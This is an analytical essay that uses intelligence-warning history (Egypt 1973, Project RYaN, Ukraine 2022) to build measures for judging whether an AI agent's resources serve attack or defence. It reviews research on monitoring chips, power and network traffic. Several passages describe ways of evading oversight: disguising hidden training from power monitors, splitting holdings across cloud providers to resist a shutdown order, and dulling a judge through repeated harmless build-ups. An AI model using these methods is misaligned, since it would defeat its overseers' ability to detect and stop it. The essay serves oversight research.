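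Observers can also grow used to a threat even when no one is trying to make them. The most visible preparations often begin weeks or months before an attack, as CIA's *Strategic Warning* points out, so a correct warning can look wrong for a long time. In October 1969 American analysts began forecasting a major North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos. According to Grabo, they repeated the forecast for eight weeks, then dropped it even though they still believed it, because officials reading it had started to ask why nothing had happened. They renewed the forecast in mid-January, and the offensive began in mid-February.

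An AI agent could dull a judge's attention much more cheaply than Egypt did. Egypt had to transport and feed its reservists, whereas an agent could gather many idle servers every night and release them every morning for little more than the rent. After a hundred nights, a judge could learn almost nothing from the gathering alone. She would need to look for a difference from the earlier nights, such as a new connection to somebody else's network.

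Israeli intelligence had also reasoned that Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel and counter the Israeli air force. Egypt instead built a dense belt of anti-aircraft missiles near the canal, which made it dangerous for Israeli aircraft to attack the troops as they crossed. These missiles could not take ground, but they were a good enough substitute for long-range bombers in an advance of a few miles. When Egyptian tanks pushed beyond most of this cover on 14 October, they suffered heavy losses.

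Grabo's rule is that if a country strengthens its air and civil defences but not its means of attack, the measures are probably defensive. If it builds up both, it is probably preparing for retaliation against its own attack. China showed no great concern with civil defence during the summer of 1950, but greatly sped up its civil defence preparations shortly before it entered the Korean War. In 1973 Egypt brought both missiles and bridging equipment to the canal, which was much more worrying than missiles alone. A judge could apply the same rule to an agent that tightens its own security in the same week that it acquires passwords to other people's systems.

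### The Soviet search for signs of a nuclear attack

Relying too much on a checklist can also do harm. In May 1981 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, told a conference of KGB officers that the United States was actively preparing for nuclear war. The KGB then began Project RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", to look for signs of this. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer analyse records of the project from the archives of the Stasi, the East German security ministry. The Stasi later built its own warning system on the Soviet model.

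In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London office a list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers were to find likely evacuation sites and shelters, estimate how much blood the blood banks held, and watch the people and buildings involved in nuclear decisions. By November 1984 the KGB had a catalogue of 292 indicators, including activity in the White House car park. Some described what the Soviet side itself would do before a war, such as slaughtering cattle in large numbers and stockpiling oil.

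The KGB had informants inside NATO headquarters who knew NATO's procedures for managing a crisis. NATO had designed these procedures to warn of a Soviet attack in time to mount a defence. The KGB and the Stasi decided that NATO could also use them to prepare an attack, so the procedures did not reassure them. A checklist that counts the other side's precautions as signs of aggression makes the security dilemma worse.

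The two services apparently never ranked their indicators or gave them numerical weights. The documents mention the danger of false conclusions but do not show that anyone decided how many signs would be enough to predict war. In 1986 the Stasi reported that it had covered 226 of the 292 indicators "in varying degrees", but did not make clear whether this meant war looked likely or unlikely.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, described a vicious circle in which headquarters required its officers to report alarming information even if they did not believe it, then became alarmed by the reports and demanded more. On his account, the number of alarming reports depended partly on how many Moscow had asked for, and a second report did not independently confirm the first.

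The best-known test of the system came on 7 November 1983, when NATO began Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practised the release of nuclear weapons. Staff put on protective gear and used a new format for nuclear messages. A larger series of exercises that autumn had already flown 16,000 American troops to Europe under radio silence. All of this matched items in the later RYaN catalogue. Gordievsky said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent urgent telegrams that reported an alert at American bases, which had not happened, and implied that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. The exercise ended on 11 November without a NATO attack. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* notes that the Soviet government knew the exercise was routine, although parts of it could still have caused alarm.

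Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. A 1990 review by an American presidential advisory board, quoted in Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The National Security Archive (2018) published Soviet documents, including a speech by Andropov, and says these confirm that senior officials feared a first strike "to varying degrees".

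Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer and a contributor to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, describes Soviet leaders as nervous but far from panic. In 1981 Andropov privately told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one, then added that he might be wrong. In May 1983 the Soviet foreign minister told colleagues that he did not think the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. East German intelligence officers thought the whole exercise was a burdensome waste of time.

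The German files cannot settle the dispute, because systematic East German collection began only in 1985. Together with Gordievsky's account, they make it likely that the checklist added to a fear that already existed. They also show that some officials saw the danger. In August 1984 a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence complained to his East German counterpart of "the problem of not getting deceived". Even so, the two services kept the project running into 1989, as the Cold War was ending.

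### Russia and Ukraine, 2021–22

In the spring of 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine, said they were exercising, and announced in April that they would go home. Many did, but much of their equipment stayed. A second build-up began that autumn, and by mid-February 2022 American officials estimated the force at 150,000 troops or more.

Officials and outside analysts could not tell from troop numbers whether this was another exercise, a threat or an invasion, so they paid close attention to fuel, ammunition and field hospitals. In late January three American officials told Reuters that Russia had also moved blood supplies close to Ukraine. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Hanna Maliar, denied it. On 15 February Russia announced that some units were returning to their bases, but Western governments saw no sign of a real withdrawal. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that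 Vladimir Putin had decided to attack. Russian troops stayed in Belarus after a joint exercise there was due to end on 20 February, and Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

Several governments had doubted that Russia would invade. General Thierry Burkhard, head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a monstrous cost and thought Russia had other options. The French were right about the cost, but they seem to have assumed that Russia's leaders saw it too, and to have given this assumption more weight than Russia's military preparations. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, publicly played down the danger in January and complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic. He may have had good reasons to say so whatever he believed, since a frightened population and a collapsing economy would have weakened Ukraine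 before any attack.

The American success is weaker evidence for logistic cues because American agencies reportedly also had secret information about Russia's plans. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies would have reached the same conclusion from field hospitals and fuel trucks alone.

### Why blood supplies meant more in 2022

The KGB and the American officials both treated blood as a sign of war, but they looked for different things. The KGB's London officers were to watch the stocks in civilian blood banks, which can rise after a successful appeal for donors and fall over a holiday. They would have needed to know what was normal to notice a meaningful change. They seem to have known very little about that, since the Nuclear Museum records that the KGB also regarded a change in the price of blood at donor centres as a credible sign of attack, when nobody in Britain paid for blood.

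Even the wording of the blood-bank task is uncertain. Schaefer and colleagues point out that the published version of the London instructions reproduces only the first page in Russian and gives the rest in English translation, which can't be checked against an original.

A full blood bank was also a poor sign of the attack the KGB feared. The United States kept about a third of its strategic nuclear forces on permanent alert, so it could have launched them without collecting blood first. An army invading by land, however, expects wounded soldiers within hours and needs blood close behind the front.

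Officials told Reuters that the Russian blood had joined a force that was already near the border and had field hospitals. Soldiers have accidents during exercises, but an exercise should need far less blood than a war. If the report was true, the blood was good evidence that Russia was preparing to fight. It could not show by itself who would attack, because Russia might also have sent blood to the front if it feared an invasion. The best reason to reject that explanation was that nobody had assembled an army to invade Russia.

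Anyone assessing AI agents should therefore be wary of counting an item such as "idle servers" or "encrypted backups" as evidence wherever it appears. Its value depends on what is normal for that agent, what else has changed, and whether the feared attack would require it.

### What the record can and cannot measure

Egypt in 1973 was a missed warning, RYaN was a false alarm, and the American assessment in 2022 was a success. People remember these cases because each was dramatic, and they have forgotten a great many build-ups that came to nothing, so these three cases can't be used to estimate how often warning works.

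For each cue, a judge needs the hit rate (the share of attacks that the cue precedes) and the false-alarm rate (the share of other build-ups in which the cue also appears). The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio. Histories of wars can help estimate the hit rate, but the estimate will be too low if observers missed the cue, or too high if historians went looking for it after they knew an attack had followed. The false-alarm rate has to come from build-ups that didn't lead to an attack, which histories of wars leave out.

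In an invented example, 10 of 100 build-ups end in attack. Field hospitals appear in 8 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 90. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the cue is useful, but the chance of attack when field hospitals are present is 8 in 26, or about 31 percent. A historian who knew about all 10 attacks but only two of the harmless build-ups with field hospitals would put the chance at 8 in 10, or 80 percent.

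Grabo also prefers to learn from crises that ended in war, because when a crisis fades nobody can be sure which of the observed steps were real preparations for an attack. This is a sensible way to learn what an attack looks like, but it reveals little about how often the same steps are not followed by one. Her confidence in logistic cues relies heavily on cases such as Czechoslovakia, where the invasion happened.

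Some outcomes are hard to classify. In 1980 and 1981 the Soviet Union led large exercises in and around Poland, and Western observers feared an invasion. Nelson records that American army intelligence in Europe dismissed warnings of an imminent invasion and warned from October 1980 that Poland was planning for martial law. Poland imposed it in December 1981. The fear of invasion might count as a false alarm, but the exercises also threatened intervention if martial law failed, and that threat may have made an invasion unnecessary. A warning can also look mistaken because it prevented the attack it predicted. People still argue about whether Egypt meant to attack in the spring of 1973.

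Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warnings fall on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. The cases here support this. In 1968 American intelligence clearly reported that the Soviet Union could invade Czechoslovakia but put off judging whether it would. In 2022 the United States correctly warned its allies but did not persuade all of them. The totals in any count of hits and misses will depend on how one classifies such cases.

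People judging AI agents could eventually have better records than the historians do, because software can log an agent's resources every hour, including the hours when nothing happens.

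## Measuring how an AI agent's holdings are arranged

Researchers can count a cue's hits and false alarms only if two observers of the same agent would record the same thing, and words like "dispersed" and "ready" are too vague for that. Most of the military cues reduce to six quantities: concentration, survivability, reach, readiness, endurance and surplus. None has an agreed definition for AI agents, but economists and engineers use similar measures for several of them, so a judge could start from those. Nobody yet knows how well the six quantities distinguish attackers from defenders.

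### Concentration and survivability

Economists measure how far a few firms dominate a market by squaring each firm's share of it and adding up the squares. The same sum works for an agent's holdings. If site *i* has a share *s*ᵢ of them, the concentration is

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Two imaginary agents each hold 1,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computing. The first keeps them all at a single site, so its concentration is 1.00. The second has 50 at each of 20 sites, so its concentration is 20 × 0.05², or 0.05. Squaring each site's share means that small sites add little to the total. A third agent with 810 accelerators at one site and 10 at each of 19 others also has 20 sites, but its concentration is 0.66.

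*Survivability* is the chance that at least a stated share of the holdings keeps working under a stated threat. Suppose each site fails independently with probability 0.3. The single-site agent keeps at least half its capacity with probability 0.70. The twenty-site agent keeps at least half if ten or more of its sites survive, and the chance of that is

$$\sum_{k=10}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{20-k} \approx 0.98$$

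On average, both agents keep 700 accelerators. Dispersal doesn't reduce the average loss, but it makes a near-total loss very unlikely.

That result depends on the sites failing independently. If all twenty belong to one cloud company, the agent would lose them all at once if the company closed its account. If the probability of that is 0.3, the agent's chance of keeping half cannot exceed 0.70, however many sites it uses, and separate site failures lower it to about 0.69. The agent's concentration is 0.05 by location but 1.00 by company, because one company controls all the hardware. A judge should therefore recalculate the concentration for anything whose loss could stop many sites together, such as a cloud account, a power line, an encryption key or a piece of software that every site runs.

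The agent could instead rent five sites from each of four companies. If each company cuts it off independently with probability 0.3, and nothing else goes wrong, it keeps at least half its capacity with probability 0.92. This arrangement protects the agent from a supplier's bankruptcy, but it also takes away an overseer's easiest way to stop it. A court order requiring all four companies to act together would bring that probability back down. Survivability therefore means little unless the threat is specified, and the judge should calculate it at least twice, once for accidents and thieves and once for a legitimate order to shut down.

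### Reach, readiness and endurance

Reach is harder to count. A useful count covers the outside systems on which the agent can do something the public cannot, such as read private files, change settings or move money. Counting every system the agent can contact would give much the same result for attackers and defenders, because almost any machine on the internet can contact almost any public website. The judge should list the agent's permissions by type, because one administrator's account at a power company matters more than a thousand newspaper subscriptions. She should also note how many of the agent's machines can use each permission. If only one tightly restricted server can log in to the power company, the other machines may add little to the agent's reach.

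Readiness depends on the time allowed, so it is a curve rather than a single number. In a hypothetical case, an agent has 200 idle accelerators that it can redirect within a minute, 200 on low-priority jobs that it can stop within ten minutes, and 600 serving customers, who would take a day to hand over. Its readiness is 0.2 at one minute, 0.4 at ten minutes and 1.0 at one day. If an attack required 300 accelerators, the agent's conversion time would be ten minutes.

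Hickey (2024) applies the same idea to civilian and military AI in *The GPT Dilemma*, arguing that the longer it takes to convert AI from civilian to military use, the easier it is to tell the two apart. He rates the distinguishability of computing power as low to medium, since a machine that models the climate can also run simulations for military planners. He also doubts that anyone can sensibly call a country's computing resources offensive or defensive, and thinks observers should first ask whether the use is civilian or military. His doubt is a strong reason not to infer much from how much compute an agent has, but a weaker reason to discount readiness and reach, which describe what the agent has done with its compute.

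*Endurance* is how long the holdings would keep working if outside supplies stopped. Each supply has its own time limit: stored energy divided by power use, money divided by daily costs, or the days left on a lease. If every supply stops at once, the shortest limit applies. Suppose the single-site agent draws 1.1 megawatts and has a battery that stores 4.4 megawatt-hours. It can run for four hours without the grid, even if it has enough money for a year.

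An agent may want long endurance because it fears being cut off, or because it plans to do something that would make others cut it off. Ordinary businesses want it too. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, developers built four data centres with their own power supply in 18 months, with a combined capacity of 2 gigawatts. On-site generation alone therefore probably has a likelihood ratio close to one.

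### Why surplus needs a threat estimate

Surplus is whatever an agent holds beyond what its stated goal needs. If the task needs 500 accelerators, both agents in the example hold 500 extra, but the twenty-site agent has no surplus once the sites it expects to lose are counted. If each site has a 0.3 chance of failing, the agent needs all 1,000 accelerators to have a 98 percent chance of keeping 500 at work. With 750 the chance would be about 61 percent, and with only 500 it would be less than one in a thousand.

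If the chance of failure at each site were 0.05, the agent would need only 600 accelerators for the same 98 percent, and the other 400 would need another explanation. So a judge cannot interpret a surplus without estimating the threat. To predict what the agent will do, she needs to know what threat the agent expects, which may be greater than her own estimate.

The single-site agent can't explain its spare accelerators as insurance against losing sites. If its one site fails, it loses everything, so its chance of keeping 500 accelerators is 0.70 whether it holds 500 or 1,000. The two agents have the same inventory, task and threat, yet insurance explains the surplus of only one of them. The Japanese and Chamberlain asked whether a force was larger than defence required. For an AI agent, the answer seems to depend partly on where the extra resources are. The single-site agent might still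 have an innocent reason for its surplus, such as a discount for buying in bulk.

### The same measures for money, energy and machines

The measures also apply to other general resources, though the physical details differ. Online accounts often have a hidden point of control, like the cloud company in the example. An agent with accounts at fifty firms may use one email address to reset all fifty passwords, so anyone who controls that address can take over every account.

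| Measure | Money and accounts | Energy | General-purpose machines, such as robots | Who could supply the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Shares of the balance by bank; shares of accounts by the address that can reset them | Shares of supply by grid connection or fuel supplier | Shares by depot and by the company that controls their software | Banks, email providers, grid operators, manufacturers |
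| Survivability | Chance that half the money stays usable if a bank freezes its accounts | Chance that half the supply continues if a substation fails | Chance that half still work if the manufacturer disables their software | An overseer who can combine several suppliers' records |
| Reach | Other people's accounts from which the agent can pay or act | Other people's equipment that it can switch on or off | Buildings and sites that they can enter | The owners of those accounts, equipment and buildings |
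| Readiness | Share it can spend within an hour | Share of stored energy it can use at once | Share that are charged, repaired and free within an hour | Banks, grid operators, depot managers |
| Endurance | Balance divided by daily costs | Stored energy divided by power use | Days of work before spare parts run out | Banks, equipment suppliers |
| Surplus | Money beyond planned costs and a reasonable reserve | Contracted power beyond planned use and backup | Machines beyond the workload and likely breakdowns | Any of these, with a plan from the agent's owner |

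### Who could see what

The company that runs an agent could log all six measures, as long as the agent acquires nothing without the company's knowledge. Outsiders have to rely on incomplete information.

A cloud provider knows how many machines the agent rents from it, how busy they are and which outside addresses they contact. But if the twenty-site agent rents from four companies, each company sees only 250 accelerators at five sites, so it would underestimate the agent's holdings by three quarters and calculate their concentration as 0.20 instead of 0.05. An agent might split its holdings like this for safety or to avoid attention. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers using the number of chips in a job to identify large training runs, but rates the method's feasibility as low because a single customer can break a large job into smaller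 ones that look innocent.

A bank can see an agent's balances and payments but not what the agent does with the things it buys. Its records may be most useful for finding other observers. For example, a judge who saw regular payments to four cloud companies would know which four to ask. This is a guess, because the recent experiments have mostly been on chips and networks.

A grid operator measures the total power that a site draws from the grid, which usually includes power used by other customers' machines. The operator may learn little about a site that generates its own power.

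Satellite images can show buildings, construction and cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group estimates the power and computing capacity of large data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The group counts cooling units and fans because AI chips give off so much heat. According to TechSpot, it cautions that its capacity estimates can vary by up to a factor of two depending on fan speed. SatVu, which sells thermal images, says they show which parts of a site are active and which substations are under load. If so, thermal images could give a rough idea of how much of a site is idle.

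Satellite images are also a useful check on owners' claims, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent layer of verification. For example, Cleanview reports that the developer Fermi America's website described a huge project as under construction, but satellite images showed no noticeable building work for months.

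Satellites could help someone judge an agent only if the agent filled most of a data centre. Epoch AI lists 96 AI data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power capacity for computing equipment, an average of about 157 megawatts each. A thousand accelerators draw roughly one megawatt, so an agent renting space for that many in an average site on the list would account for less than 1 percent of the site's capacity, far below the error in the estimate.

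A rival agent sees the least. It can record attempts to enter its own systems and perhaps watch encrypted traffic pass between others. The agent being judged may also have good reason to withhold information from a rival. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on monitoring agreements between the United States and China, points out that the records a monitor would want, such as chip inventories, connections, utilisation and network traffic, would also reveal how fast a state can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Similarly, an accurate map of what an agent depends on would help its defenders, its overseers and anyone who wanted to destroy it. An agent's refusal to let a rival measure it is therefore weak evidence of aggression, though refusing its own overseer is harder to excuse.

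### What power and hardware records reveal

To measure readiness, a judge has to know which chips are idle, and to measure surplus she has to know how much of the work is for the stated task. Several studies from 2026 tested whether an observer can tell what kind of work a chip is doing without reading the programs or data. Most tried to distinguish *training* (building or adjusting an AI model) from other work such as *inference* (running a finished model).

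The easiest records to collect are the chips' own readings of power, temperature, memory use and activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters once a second on nine models of graphics processor, or GPU, the most common kind of accelerator. Their classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It flagged 98.9 percent of training and 3.06 percent of other work, so training was about 32 times as likely to be flagged (the likelihood ratio). They also tested twenty families of methods for disguising training, and accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest to detect.

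This method suits a cloud provider watching an agent, because a customer who rents a GPU normally controls neither the host computer nor the readings. An agent that owns its hardware could forge the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a current sensor around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models the classifier had not been trained on. Training stood out because power dips briefly when the model is updated at the end of each round.

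The most effective disguise tested was mixing small updates into a stream of ordinary inference. A classifier trained on the other disguises detected it only 48 to 88 percent of the time, but adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98 percent. The four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The results come from a single GPU, and an observer would need physical access to install the sensor.

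Another approach is to learn what permitted work looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, did this with 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, treating idling and inference as permitted. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. An overseer with such a monitor could learn almost at once that an agent's idle machines had started unfamiliar work.

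The monitor's reliability depends heavily on the recordings it learns from. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the alarm stayed on for 99.97 percent of idle time. An overseer would notice that quickly, but she might not notice if the recordings that set the alarm threshold accidentally included training. Adding 18 short stretches of training to 340 stretches of permitted work made the monitor miss every part of one hidden run, without any extra false alarms. Egypt's repeated exercises had a similar effect on Israeli analysts.

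A judge without access to the chips might meter the whole building's power use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of large training runs, in which thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Their method follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. When it averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32 percent.

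An operator could disguise the rhythm of training by varying the amount of work in each round. The strongest version of this disguise hid training in 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the method still caught 87 percent of such runs within a day, with about one false alarm per thousand days of honest use. In small experiments, training with this disguise needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same result.

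These figures come from simulated power data, and the simulated inference has not been compared with real measurements. Kimpson and colleagues add that other loads with a regular rhythm would also set off the detector, and that a battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm. An agent might install such a battery to improve its endurance, but the battery could also hide the rhythm from the grid operator.

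### Why power says little about quantity

Surplus depends on the amount of work as well as its kind, and here power records are much weaker. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that the energy used by each arithmetic operation depends on the number format, the voltage and even the values being multiplied. An operator can do the declared work cheaply and spend the energy saved on something else. Let *D* be the number of declared operations, each of which could honestly cost anything from *r*_low to *r*_high. If a hidden operation costs at least *r*_hidden, and the energy for cooling and other overheads is uncertain by *U*, then

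$$\text{hidden operations} \le \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,D + U}{r_{\text{hidden}}}$$

In a made-up example, an agent declares 100 units of work, and an honest agent could use between 1 and 1.5 joules on each. This agent uses only 1 joule per unit, but the observer must accept a total of up to 150 joules as honest, which leaves 50 joules for hidden work. If hidden work takes half a joule per unit, the agent can do another 100 units, provided the machine has time for them.

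In measurements on NVIDIA A100 GPUs, an observer with only a power meter could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A real machine may be unable to reach this upper limit, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy did hide work equal to at least 41 percent of capacity. A judge with only a power meter therefore can't tell whether an agent's task uses all 1,000 of its accelerators or leaves half of them free for something else. With the tightest extra restrictions, including letting the observer rerun the declared work under known conditions, the limit fell to 5.9 percent. Cryptographic proof of use might eventually help.

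Knowing for certain whether an agent is training a model or running inference would not settle whether the work is meant for defence or attack. A training run may produce better defences or better attacks. An agent breaking into a network would mostly be running inference, as would one answering customers' questions, so a monitor that treats inference as permitted would probably not flag the break-in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may themselves become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge.

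### What network traffic adds

Network traffic bears more directly on whether an agent is attacking, because an attack on someone else's system usually has to cross a network. The contents are often encrypted, but the size, timing and direction of the packets remain visible. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, used only these features to identify which of ten AI models was answering (97.7 percent accuracy), which of six categories a user's request belonged to (76.7 percent) and which of ten tasks a team of agents was doing (up to 90.7 percent). They could still detect a team's task from a single member's traffic. A rival able to observe the traffic could try this without permission. But the classifier could only assign tasks from the fixed list it was trained on, and an agent outside the laboratory may be doing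 something else.

The experiment most relevant to attack and defence used *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of traffic from 3,114 agent runs. Some agents did ordinary work, such as answering questions or assessing scientific evidence, while others wrote attack code or broke into a deliberately vulnerable practice website. The experiment tested whether thirteen existing methods of traffic analysis could pick out the malicious runs. All had an accuracy above 90 percent, but the test contained 189 harmless runs and only 20 malicious ones, so a method that called every run harmless would have scored 90.4 percent. Seven of the thirteen missed more than half of the malicious runs, and the methods performed worst when an attack followed the same steps as ordinary work.

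FlowLens caught only 4 of the 20 malicious runs but raised no false alarms, so its alarms deserved attention, but the absence of one was almost no evidence that a run was harmless. Another method, Deep Fingerprinting, caught 17 of the 20 and raised two false alarms. An alarm from it was therefore about 80 times as likely in a malicious run as in a harmless one, though with so few malicious runs the true likelihood ratio could be very different. The malicious tasks were of just three types, and none of the agents was building up resources for a later attack.

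Tapping the connections between servers may be the most practical way for a judge to see where an agent can reach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers these taps somewhat easier to install than taps on the links between individual chips, which carry far more data, but warns that they show less and that encryption may hide the contents. The addresses at each end of a connection can still be informative. Li and colleagues masked them so that the methods could not memorise which addresses belonged to which task, but a cloud provider would normally know them. A judge could learn more about reach from a new connection between an agent's idle servers and a company it has never dealt with than from the size or timing of the packets.

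## Looking for other explanations of the same arrangement

A new connection between an agent's idle servers and an unfamiliar company may be the start of an attack, or the agent may have found a customer. The likelihood ratios so far have mostly compared attackers with defenders, but most agents with a lot of compute will probably just be doing paid work as cheaply as they can.

Leaving out agents that do ordinary business can make a cue look far stronger than it is. In an invented example, 80 in 100 attackers keep their compute at one site and only 10 in 100 defenders do, so attackers are 8 times as likely to use a single site. But if there are nine business agents for every defender, and 70 in 100 of those use a single site because it is cheaper, then 64 in 100 of all non-attackers use one. Attackers are then only 1.25 times as likely as non-attackers to use a single site. The same problem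 affects every cue that ordinary business might also produce.

### What ordinary business produces

Heavy computing is usually cheapest when it is concentrated in one place. Chips that train one large model have to exchange results constantly, which is fastest when they are close together, and a single site needs only one power contract and one maintenance crew.

Dispersal can also have an ordinary explanation. A business may put servers near its users to shorten delays, rent them wherever spare capacity is cheap, or keep some in a particular country because the law requires it. Dispersed machines can also carry out an attack. In October 2016 attackers used Mirai, a program that had taken over a huge number of home cameras and routers, to flood Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, with traffic. Twitter and other large sites became unreachable for many users. The cameras and routers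 were spread very widely, but the better evidence of their purpose was that the attackers were using them without their owners' consent.

Attackers want a protected base because they expect retaliation or police raids, and some hosting companies make a business of ignoring complaints about their customers. But clients, insurers and regulators also insist on encryption and backups, so much of the hardening a judge sees will be there because a contract required it.

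Readiness often comes from planning for breakdowns. If a business wants to keep serving all its customers after losing any one of three equal sites, the other two must be able to carry the whole load, so a third of its capacity is idle on a normal day. Many cloud customers also set their software to rent more servers when traffic rises and release them when it falls. From outside, this can look like rapid mobilisation. Ordinary scaling follows demand, so the judge can compare the extra servers with the number of customers they had to serve, and look for another explanation if there was no demand for them.

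Reach is the hardest of these to interpret from a count alone. A payroll agent may be able to move money out of hundreds of companies' accounts because those companies use it to pay their staff. The judge would learn more by asking who granted each permission and whether the agent's work uses it. If a bookkeeping agent can log in to a power station but never does, that access is harder to explain than the payroll agent's access to accounts it uses all day.

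### Training across separate sites

The efficient arrangement can also change. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of a model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. The sites send each other far less data than in standard training, so the distance between them matters less.

In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect produced INTELLECT-2 by further training an existing model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on machines contributed from around the world. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Scattered machines can generate those attempts separately. Large companies connect their sites over much faster private links. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes training across several data centres at once,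 and in November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked new sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work as one system. Epoch AI argued the same year that developers could spread a ten-gigawatt training run over sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expected them to build very large single sites first.

INTELLECT-2 was small beside the leading companies' models, so it is weak evidence about what anyone could do at the largest scale with borrowed machines. Still, a move away from single sites would matter to a judge. If only 40 in 100 ordinary businesses used a single site, the ratio in the earlier example would rise from 1.25 to about 2.2. But attackers can adopt the same methods, and if only 45 in 100 of them stayed at one site, the ratio would fall back to about 1.2. A careful estimate of the ratio from 2024 could be wrong two years later even if agents' aims had not changed.

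Dispersal also becomes weaker evidence that an agent is arranging its resources for survival as spreading out reduces efficiency less. When the loss of efficiency was large, an agent that spread out anyway probably had a reason, such as fear of losing a site.

### When a close look gives too much away

Arms inspectors face a similar difficulty when a civilian product and a weapon look alike. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that whether states can agree to limit a technology depends partly on its "distinguishability", or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Jervis asked instead how easily an observer can tell attack from defence. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical features, how people develop, produce and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it to military use.

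Their other property is *integration*, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology reveals much more than the inspector came to check. For example, an inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones also learns how many drones the country could build in a war. When distinguishability is poor, an inspector must look more closely, and high integration makes that closer look more dangerous to the state that allows it.

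To test this, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. Some changed over time, which gave 29 cases. They rated each case high or low on both properties and examined what happened when states tried to negotiate limits.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets since 1970. States reached agreements with few information problems | 16 cases, including warships. States reached many agreements, with no inspections or tightly restricted ones |
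| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States reached some agreements, several with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones. Almost every attempt failed |

The one agreement in the last group, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

Missiles and space rockets became easier to distinguish because their arrangement changed. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for satellites and warheads. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. American intelligence could now tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Peaceful and hostile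 spacecraft became harder to distinguish, since a vehicle that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

Compute seems to belong in the worst group. In an appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate high-performance computers, semiconductors and electricity as low in distinguishability and high in integration. They offer these ratings only as a quick illustration, having excluded all three from the study because they are not weapons. They warn that including such technologies would exaggerate their theory's success, since states have had little reason to limit them.

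The study has other limits, since a simple high or low rating leaves a lot to judgement, one of the four groups has only two cases, and telling a bank's computer from an army's is a different task from telling a defender's from an attacker's. But the rockets are an encouraging example for anyone who hopes to learn from posture, because deployment was a large part of what separated missiles from space rockets. Deployment is also the only one of the four features likely to help with AI agents, as an attacker's servers look the same as a defender's, come from the same factories and convert quickly. However, missiles had to survive an enemy attack and space rockets did not, which gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to house the two differently. It is not obvious that attacking and defending agents have a similar reason to arrange their resources differently.

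High integration is less of an obstacle for the company that runs an agent, because the company can usually read the agent's records without exposing anything to an outsider. A rival that saw those records would learn about other customers' work as well as the agent's weak points.

### Intrusion for defence and for attack

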